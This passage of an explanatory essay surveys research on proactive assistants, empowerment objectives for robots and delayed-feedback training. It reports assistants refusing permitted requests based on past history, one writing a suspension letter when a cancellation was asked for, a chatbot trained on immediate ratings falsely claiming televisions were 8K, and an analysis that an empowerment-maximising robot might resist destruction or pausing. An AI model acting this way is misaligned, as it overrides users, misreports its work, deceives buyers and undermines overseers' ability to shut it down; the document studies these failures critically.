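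Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), and purchases through ChatGPT also need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). These rules limit what a dot does but not how often it sends messages, and every request for approval is another message. "May be relevant" is also a low standard, since an update that the user has a one-in-five chance of wanting would meet it. OpenAI's announcement of texting gives no figures on how many of these messages people welcome, so we do not know which of the two thresholds in the example a dot is closer to.

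Some users want this kind of initiative but also want to limit it. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Menshu asked for a ChatGPT that raises things at the right time, with quiet hours, a choice of topics, a frequency setting and an off switch. A user who sets quiet hours is in effect telling the system that an unwanted message is worse at night.

The argument for initiative is that people cannot ask for help they don't know about. OpenAI's Fidji Simo, quoted in Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), likened Pulse to the personal assistants of the wealthy. But a good human assistant knows which subjects to leave alone. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse, Meta's agent, reminded a Meta employee on her personal phone to answer a message her sister had sent on the encrypted service Signal. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent,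 early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes employees' concerns that Muse could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

The employee may well have wanted to answer her sister, so p could have been high. But learning that an agent knows about a private message is unpleasant even when the reminder is useful. If the shock does 3 units of harm and the reminder brings 2 units of benefit, the total is negative even at p = 1, and the agent should never send the reminder. We can't infer from these isolated incidents how often Muse's messages are welcome.

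People also disagree about robots that speak first, as the volunteers in the mock hospital storeroom showed, so a single default is unlikely to suit everyone.

### When an assistant remembers an earlier wish

Memory usually helps a system estimate p, but it can mislead when someone changes their mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that let their picture of a user from earlier exchanges override the current instruction without permission. In one public report, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, accused the user of procrastinating and refused.

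A refusal based on earlier interactions can also be what the user wants, if the user set the rule behind it. A programmer who was learning to design software told an assistant not to write complete code, then later asked for some. The assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

To test the pattern, Yang had six models discuss the removal of an employee, Alex, over ten rounds with a simulated executive. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted their conclusion, such as an offer to bring Alex back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When Yang retested five of the models without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message. However, 36 per cent of the delivered messages contained changes that nobody had requested, such as added apologies. Newer models may behave differently.

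Yang then measured how such behaviour affects people. In an invented scenario, 360 adults worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a start-up they had invested in. They later decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Each person received one of several scripted replies at random.

| Assistant's reply | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
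|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation letter | 88% | 88% |
| Asks whether they want to hear its view first | 61% | 61% |
| Questions the decision, citing their earlier reasons | 47% | 47% |
| Questions the decision without citing them | 55% | 55% |
| Openly resists, citing the shared history | 60% | 60% |
| Writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 87% | 12% |

Even a polite question reduced the share of people who sent the letter by 27 percentage points, although people who repeated their instruction got the letter at once. Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for decisions with high enough stakes. But not sending the letter isn't always a loss, and some people may have been glad of the chance to reconsider. Of the 61 people who were asked the question, 37 chose to hear the assistant's view, and about two-thirds of those ended up preferring to suspend. However,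 people with doubts were probably also more likely to listen.

The substituted letter is more worrying. Participants rated the assistant that wrote it as no more eager to change their minds than the one that obeyed. Forty-five of the 60 people in this group sent the wrong letter, and 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. A company that measured only annoyance and completed tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong. The scenario probably exaggerates the danger, since people with real money at stake might read the letter more carefully. Participants were also not firmly committed to cancelling, as 43 per cent of those whose assistant obeyed ended up preferring to suspend.

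An assistant can make this mistake through ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Suppose its records suggest that a user is nine times as likely to want to keep an investment as to cancel it, and she then asks to cancel. If people who want to cancel are 20 times as likely to make that request as people who don't, the odds that she wants to keep it fall to 9 to 20, a probability of 0.31. An assistant that intervenes only when this probability exceeds 0.6 does as she asks, while one with a threshold of 0.2 steps in to protect a wish she has given up. Yang argues that a permissible instruction should govern the task even when it departs from the user's past. That history could still be a reason to check with the user.

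### When silence is the mistake

Staying silent can also do much more harm than in these examples. The table shows how far the threshold moves with some invented values for benefit and harm.

| Decision | Gain if the person wants help | Cost if not | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting neater code while a programmer is typing | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Suggesting it after she has committed her work | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
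| Calling a neighbour after a possible fall | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |

An assistant with a single threshold of 0.33 would interrupt the programmer's typing when she probably did not want it to, and would ignore a one-in-four chance that someone was lying injured on the floor.

A very low threshold produces many false alarms. When p is only just high enough to justify a call, about 20 calls in 21 are false alarms. The calculation counts each as a loss of 10 points, but a neighbour who has come round for nothing several times may stop coming, and the person may unplug the robot.

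Asking "Are you all right?" first would prevent many of these calls, provided that the robot does not treat silence as LookOut did. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a man on the floor is hurt. If he is fine, he will answer 95 per cent of the time, but if he is hurt, only half the time. When no answer comes, the chance that he is hurt rises to

(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

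An unanswered question about a meeting is a good reason to leave someone alone. Here it is a reason to call.

Systems that learn from feedback may also overlook their failures to offer help, because these may leave no record, while unwanted help is recorded when the user dismisses it. LookOut could detect some of its omissions because users who wanted the calendar opened it themselves. A man who cannot reach the phone, or a woman with dementia who no longer knows what to ask for, cannot correct a system this way.

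Chatbots face a similar problem with users in danger. OpenAI advises people who might be unable to stay safe to contact a crisis helpline or the emergency services right away, but this only works if they are able to do so. In May 2026 OpenAI also introduced a safety feature called Trusted Contact, which can notify someone who has accepted an invitation, according to its help pages. Like the programmer's rule about code, arranging a contact in advance gives people a say before they may be unable to speak for themselves.

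The same approach could work for falls. Louis, the fictional householder who wanted nobody to know about his falls, could decide how long the robot waits for him to get up and whom it calls, but not whether it calls at all.

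## Objectives that reward the person's own control

An assistant that estimates what people want will sometimes be wrong, however carefully its designers set the threshold for acting. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding machines for how much difference a person's own actions make, which a machine can work out without knowing what the person wants. A robot with this objective would receive less reward if it stood in the doorway between a woman's armchair and the kitchen, even if it did not know she wanted to go to the kitchen.

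The idea began as an account of how a robot or an animal might behave without an assigned task. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's rule of always acting to increase the number of choices. An assistive robot applies this rule to the choices of the person it helps.

### Control in bits

Researchers call the measure empowerment. It compares what a person does, A, with the state of the world some time later, S, using a quantity called mutual information:

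I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice between four equally likely possibilities has two. If the person's actions don't affect the later state, the two terms are equal and subtracting one from the other gives zero. The designer chooses the horizon, which is how far ahead to look.

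The result also depends on how often the person takes each action. The standard definition uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest value:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that empowerment describes how a person could affect the world, not what they actually do. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can produce.

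Suppose a woman is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. All she can do is choose a door and try to go through it.

| What the robot does | Where she may end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves all four doors clear | Any of four rooms | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Blocks two doors | Two rooms, or still in the hall | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Carries her to the room it has guessed | One room | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
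| Carries her to a room at random | Any of four rooms | 0 bits |
| Carries her to the room she chooses | Any of four rooms | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

A robot that carries her to where it guesses she wants to go scores zero on empowerment even when the guess is right, because she would have ended up there whatever she did. But if she cannot walk, a robot that carries her where she chooses raises her empowerment from 0 to 2 bits.

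Effective empowerment is the mutual information under her actual behaviour, so unlike the maximum, it gives more weight to the doors she uses more often. Suppose she goes to the kitchen half the time, the bedroom a quarter of the time, and the study and bathroom an eighth each. With every door clear, her effective empowerment is 1.75 bits. Blocking the study and bathroom lowers it to 1.5 bits, while blocking the kitchen and bedroom lowers it to 1.06. The maximum is 1.58 bits with either pair blocked.

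But effective empowerment is zero for a person whose actions never vary. If someone always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment stays at zero whether the kitchen door is clear or blocked, so a robot that maximised it would have no reason to keep that door clear.

### Clearing a path without knowing where it leads

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned empowerment into a reward for assistants. The title stands for Assistance via Empowerment, and the reward has two parts:

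reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers things the robot should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. Their example also has four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal guesses wrong and opens door B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening the other two, because one is too small for her and the other leads to the same place as C.

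They compared the two approaches in a simulation. A person stood in the centre of a grid with a block on each side, trying to reach a goal that the assistant could not see. Only the assistant could move the blocks.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers which of two goals is right, when one of them is | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers which of two goals is right, when neither is | 55% | 3.3 |
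| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistants no new information, so the block stayed. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved it, because the block stopped her from stepping onto that square. However, the empowerment assistant was slower, and inference was clearly better when the two possible goals included the right one. Inference also did well when the person started in a corner, with success rates of at least 90 per cent.

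Calculating empowerment properly takes too long for a machine that has to respond to someone in real time, so Du and colleagues used a faster estimate. From the current position, the program simulates ten random sequences of actions and uses the variance of the end points to measure how widely they are spread.

However, a wider spread of end points doesn't always mean more choice. Two rooms 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 and offer 1 bit of choice, while four rooms in a row, spaced 2 metres apart, have a variance of 5 and offer 2 bits. The estimate would favour the two rooms. Gusts of wind also spread the end points, so the estimate can rise without any gain in control.

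### Twenty people and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues tested this estimate with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program, which could not see where the flags were, received the player's commands and could override them. Twenty people played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on the game's own reward, and 50 with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 33 per cent with the second.

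The second copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer, but it is less clear that players had more control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. On average, players also slightly agreed that the second copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5, where 4 is neutral), though they agreed more strongly about the other (5.35).

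The bonus could not have prevented this, because the player and copilot fly the same craft. The spread of the craft's end points shows how controllable it is, not who controls it. A copilot could earn the bonus by keeping the craft steady while ignoring the player.

When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, whose goal was to land, and hovered instead. Hovering makes sense if the aim is to keep options open, because a craft in the air can still go to many places, unlike one that has landed.

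### Learning from the person's own behaviour

Simulating random actions works less well as the world gets more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used effective empowerment instead and trained a neural network to estimate it from experience. The network learns to pick out the later state that really followed a given situation from among states that followed other situations. It does this once with the person's action included and once without it. Up to a constant, the difference between its two scores estimates

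log [ P(later state, knowing the person's action) / P(later state, not knowing it) ]

With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit if knowing the action doubles the probability of the state that occurred, and zero if it makes no difference. The assistant receives this value as its reward. Rewards add up over time, so moving an obstacle now can increase the assistant's total reward by giving the person more influence later.

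In Du's grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the old one, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than the old one, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The team then tried Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, where a program trained to imitate people took the human's place. The table shows the average rewards in three kitchens.

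| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du's method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random actions | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, both rival methods did worse than acting at random, so a helper with the wrong objective can get badly in the way. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. The reward encourages following the partner's lead, but someone in a hurry for soup might have preferred the assistant to fill the nearly full pot.

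Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and success:

√empowerment ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β is how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. Higher empowerment raises the minimum that people can achieve on average. The proof applies when the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The last condition is unrealistic, since someone making tea is more likely to want the kettle on the stove than in the bath. The result also covers only the average over all goals, so it guarantees nothing about a particular person's goal.

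### An assistant that stops at a decision

Programming assistants can begin with useful code but continue past a point where the programmer had a choice to make. The programmer accepts the whole block and then has to repair the part that rests on the assistant's wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop sooner.

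Their method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. The assistant learns to supply the longest continuation for which

P(continuation) > 2^(−η)

where a smaller η (eta) makes it more cautious. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the fourth has a probability of 0.4 because the programmer could reasonably do several things. The first three together have a probability of 0.94, and all four have 0.38. With η at 0.32 the threshold is 0.8, so the assistant writes three pieces and stops.

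Ellis and colleagues reason that a programmer has little influence over a program while writing code that anyone could have predicted, so their assistant writes that code for her and stops where she next has a real choice to make. It does not ask her what she wants, because they wanted to avoid interrupting people with questions.

Eighteen people tried Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower.

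| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that people accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each against 21, but had about 120 fewer to reject or ignore. That is a better result for them unless the four extra suggestions were unusually valuable. The comparison does not establish that the stopping rule caused the difference, because Empower was also trained on programming problems and the other assistant was not. The study also used η = 4, chosen after a pilot, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06, so the assistant in the example would have continued past the choice.

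Simulations in which another language model played the programmer gave a fairer comparison. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with a model trained on the same problems without the stopping rule. All the tasks were competition puzzles, and ordinary software may be harder to predict.

Predictability is also an imperfect guide to importance. A variable's name is hard to predict but matters little, while ticking a box to share medical records may be predictable and important. The method is poorly suited to beginners, who often need to practise writing the code that an expert finds too obvious to type.

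### When one person's gain is another's loss

A robot could clear one resident's path by pushing a chair into someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a set of simulations called Disempower-Grid. A user and a bystander walk to separate goals on a five-by-five grid, where boxes can block their way. The assistant's training takes only the user into account. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random.

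They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

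The rates range from 27 to 96 per cent overall, but the highest for an assistant that maximised empowerment was 56 per cent. The paper counts any loss, however small, so an assistant no worse than a random one might still produce a loss in about half the layouts, but 96 per cent is far too high for that explanation.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

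Assistants also caused losses by where they put boxes and where they stood. One assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, much like the robot in the doorway. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box.

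Some actions increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. A theorem in the paper shows that the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant takes these actions more often than the random one does and the extra losses exceed anything the bystander gains elsewhere. For example, ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits add up to a loss of at least 3 bits. If the bystander gains at most 2 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 1 bit. The theorem only adds up gains and losses and does not show how often real assistants will meet its conditions, but it does show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment without any hostile aim.

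Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment can help the bystander. The team tested this in 110 further layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. In a home, somebody would have to decide how to weigh a visitor's freedom of movement against that of the person who needs the robot, and the robot would have to know what every visitor can do.

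### Useless options and too many options

People do not always want to keep their options open. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might try to talk them out of having the child.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person can have many options and still be unable to reach any of their goals. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can either let the person reach any of the goals, or block them all and provide a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. On each move the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, or 3 bits of empowerment per move and 9 bits over three moves. Letting the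 person reach the goals gives only 3.7 bits, because there are 13 possible histories: the person reaches one of four goals on one of three moves, or never reaches any. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

The example is deliberately extreme. In 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, empowerment and a score based on attainable goals ranked situations similarly, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement), but the top-ranked situation often differed.

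One solution is to count goals instead of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, imagine a person pursuing each possible goal in turn, and write C for the chance of reaching it, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power is then

power = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

They recommend setting ζ (zeta) to 2, which favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. Four doors that always open give 2 bits, while four doors that each open half the time give 0 bits, because the sum inside the brackets is only 4 × 0.5² = 1.

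This formula also accounts for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. For example, a person facing k options might be about 7.4 times as likely to choose the one she wants as any given alternative.

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Power | Ordinary empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

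Ordinary empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, but power as measured by Heitzig and Potham's formula is highest at six options. A robot using the formula would therefore limit the number of options it offers. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, the robot asks once before obeying a person who gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. The formula accounts only for mistakes, not for the tiredness that comes from having to choose at all.

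Counting options also leaves out what people care about. Sharma and colleagues look instead at whether a person's beliefs, judgements and actions remain their own. Someone might have twenty options and choose the one a chatbot has flattered her into wanting. Sharma's team suggests that assistants could check in with users from time to time and remember what they value, though neither would change the number of options.

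### Why practice looks like a loss

When people practise a skill with less help, they can usually do less for a while. A robot that looks only a short way ahead takes this loss into account but not the later gain in skill. Disempower-Grid's assistants, for example, looked only three steps ahead.

Looking further ahead is not enough if the robot assumes that its help will always be available. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke can reach eight places with a robot arm's help (3 bits) but only two without it (1 bit). For 20 days, the robot reduces its help so that she practices and can reach four places a day (2 bits). Afterward, she could reach four places without the robot and still reach eight with its full help.

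If the robot never fails, full help gives her 300 bits over 100 days and practice gives her 280, because she gains nothing from a skill she never has to use. But if the robot is unavailable on a share q of days, the totals are

full help: 300 − 200q

practice first: 280 − 100q

Practice is better only if q is above 0.2, meaning the robot is expected to be out of action more than one day in five. Over 1,000 days, this threshold drops to one day in 50. The objective therefore has to include both a long future and the possibility that the help will end. Assist-as-needed controllers avoid this calculation by letting help decay.

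Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem. They suggest making the system assume a small risk that it will start to act at random, or even work against people. This would give it a reason to prepare them to manage without it. Without this assumption, dependence may make a machine harder to switch off. In their analysis, a robot would probably prevent its own destruction, because being destroyed would permanently reduce what the person can do. It would usually let people pause it, but it might refuse those who rely on it most, because they could do far less without it.

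These conclusions come from mathematics and simple models. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also included a learning experiment in a small grid and called for tests with real people.

Influence is also harder to measure with real people. Every move in a grid is deliberate, but a robot at home has to work out which of a person's movements count as actions. Myers and colleagues list this problem among the main limitations of their method. A hand tremor that knocks over a cup has a large effect on what happens next, so a measure that doesn't separate accidents from deliberate actions would count it as influence. A robot that steadied the cup would then lose reward for doing what the person wanted.

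### Counting, guessing and asking

A simpler alternative is to count the places a person can reach. Yang and colleagues describe one such assistant, developed by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, which requires information only about where the person can go, not what they do. That avoids the problem with tremors. But the count is the same for a robot that lets the woman in the hall choose a room and one that carries her to a room at random. Empowerment distinguishes the two because it measures whether her choice affects where she ends up.

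Inferring the goal has the opposite strengths. In Du's grid, it saved about two steps when the right goal was among the two candidates, but left the person stuck 45% of the time when it was not. The method is reasonable for a robot that fetches one of two drinks, where a mistake is easy to correct, but poor for one that moves heavy furniture, unless the person can easily tell it to stop.

Asking can settle the matter if the person is able to answer. Suppose all four doors are blocked and the robot has time to clear only one before the woman arrives. Her empowerment will be the same whichever door it clears. If her habits suggest a 70 per cent chance that she wants the kitchen, guessing the kitchen would be wrong three times in ten. Asking would avoid those mistakes but interrupt her. If she can't answer, the robot can clear the kitchen door first and then the others, so that she can still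 choose a different room.

Heitzig and Potham propose a similar compromise. The robot would start by weighting every possible goal equally and adjust the weights as it learned about the person. How fast it learned and forgot would determine whether it mostly kept options open or served the goal it expected the person to have. If it learned too fast and forgot too slowly, it would stop keeping the study door clear, and she would find it blocked on the one day she wanted to go in.

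## Delayed feedback, developers' rules and the law

People can often judge help better once they know how it turned out. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has everything she needs, she will probably rate the chatbot highly at the time, even if she finds out a week later that it was wrong. Developers mostly train on these early ratings because they can collect them immediately, but they could train on ratings given after people know the outcome.

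### Rating advice after the purchase

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's replies and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moves the comparison later. A user talks to the chatbot and then makes a decision, such as which television to buy. A program called a world model simulates the result, for example whether the television has the 8K screen the user needed. After the simulation, a judge decides which of two interactions was better, and the chatbot learns from that decision.

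An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 to the user if the screen is 8K and −1 if it is not, while buying nothing is worth 0. The television is not 8K, but the chatbot says it is, and the user is 90 per cent convinced. At that moment the purchase looks to her as if it is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest chatbot would have left her with 0, so the lie gets the better rating. Once she knows the result, the lie is worth −1, which is worse than the 0 from an honest answer.

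The world model's predictions can be useful even when they are uncertain. If it gives the television a 30 per cent chance of being 8K, the purchase averages −0.4, which is still worse than buying nothing. The chatbot cannot raise this figure by sounding more convincing, because the conversation is not an input to the world model. This removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the world model wrongly puts the chance at 70 per cent, the purchase averages 0.4 and training rewards the sale.

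Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, using small open models that are now outdated. The chatbot could see every feature of three options, but the user could not. A larger model played the user, the judge and the world model. When the judge gave its verdict right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the user fell. In the shopping task the benefit dropped below zero, and in one example the chatbot claimed that two televisions were 8K when neither was. When the judge gave its verdict with hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

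The team then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated their chatbot once after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest one that would have met the need divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a $400 product would have met the need scored 0.8.

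| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two.

The shoppers had assigned needs and read prewritten replies, whereas real customers might check a claim before spending their own money. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before the second rating, so that rating could not reflect whether the chatbot had wrongly put them off a good television. Similarly, a robot's failure to offer help may leave no record. Hindsight training on shopping also reduced sycophancy on a general test, but only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

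### What a later rating can miss

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some people will have left by the time the company asks. Suppose a companion helped 60 of its first 100 users. Three months later, 30 of those 60 answer a survey favourably and four of the other 40 answer unfavourably. The approval rate is then 88 per cent, although the companion helped only 60 per cent of users. The company also has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of conversations led to each result, and keep records of people's private lives until it can do so.

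A simulation avoids the wait for feedback, but it is easiest to trust when the result is simple to check, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. Nobody has a similarly simple check for loneliness, and trials of companions disagree about the effects of a month's use, let alone a year's. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for situations that unfold over several stages.

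Dependence creates a problem that delaying feedback can't solve. A woman might gradually stop phoning her sister after she starts talking to a companion, then say a year later that the companion has been good for her because her evenings would be empty without it. She may be right about her evenings now, but she is comparing life with the companion to losing it today. The relevant comparison is with the year she would have had if she had never started, which she can't observe. She will therefore rate the companion higher if it has made her other options worse.

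Asking her at the start what she hoped to gain would provide a second standard. It shouldn't automatically take priority, because people are entitled to change their minds, and someone who wanted a companion for practising Spanish may come to value the companionship. If the two judgements differ, a company could compare her with similar people who never had the companion, or see how she gets on without it.

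Later ratings are most useful when people learn something between using a system and rating it. A student who rates a homework assistant after an unaided exam has new evidence about what she learned, but she has very little if she rates it after another month of using it for every assignment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers can also set rules for how a model should treat people's choices and train it to follow them. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

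*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that limit both obedience and guessing at what users want. A model that aims for immediate approval fails people in cases they did not anticipate. But one that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. This would rule out what the assistant did in Yang's experiment, where it wrote a letter suspending an investment that the user had asked to cancel.

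OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is necessary because a student may benefit from a long session, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial, and average session length cannot settle that. In a version of the Spec published earlier, OpenAI (2025) had already told models to respect people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

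How far any of this applies depends on who runs the product. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave developers wide latitude on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument is reasonable for restrictions, but it works badly for a companion that hints at a secret when the user says goodbye, because the hint kept people talking without increasing their desire to quit. The 2025 Spec also ruled out using the models to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that this red line is unchanged, but only a broad reading would apply it to a hint.

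Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model and relies more on judgement. Anthropic does not want Claude to flatter people or to aim for engagement or reliance. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who does not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

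Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than a thumbs-up, but it has the same weakness as a later rating: the woman who no longer phones her sister might endorse her reliance even after careful thought. Even if she does, Anthropic's concern that people have other sources of support gives Claude a reason to ask about the sister. OpenAI's more explicit rules are easier for outsiders to check, although Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

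### Evidence that training worked

Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has published tests in which newer models comply with the Spec more often than older ones, but part of the difference arises because the older models were judged by rules written after their release.

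The most specific published result concerns emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. After an update in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations, Search Engine Journal reported. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. They measure what the model wrote, not whether users changed their behaviour, for example by seeing friends more often.

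Written rules did not prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update either. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode to show the gap between what developers promise and how their models behave. A rule has little effect if training rewards the behaviour it prohibits and nobody tests for that behaviour. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and says it will report such gaps in the documents it publishes with its models.

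### Break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI began asking ChatGPT users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Such a reminder is easy to add, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it helps people who are staying only on impulse.

A reminder's effect depends heavily on when it appears. California and New York both set the reminder at three hours of continuing use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour timer would probably never have gone off. Such a timer is worth having for people who talk through the night, but it misses someone who opens an app 20 times a day for five minutes at a time.

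The content of the reminder also matters. Many proposed laws would have the chatbot repeat that it is not human. Luria, the researcher interviewed by Karpas, thinks this misses the point, since nearly all users already know it. A message that the user has been talking for three hours is more informative, because she may not have noticed.

### What companion laws require

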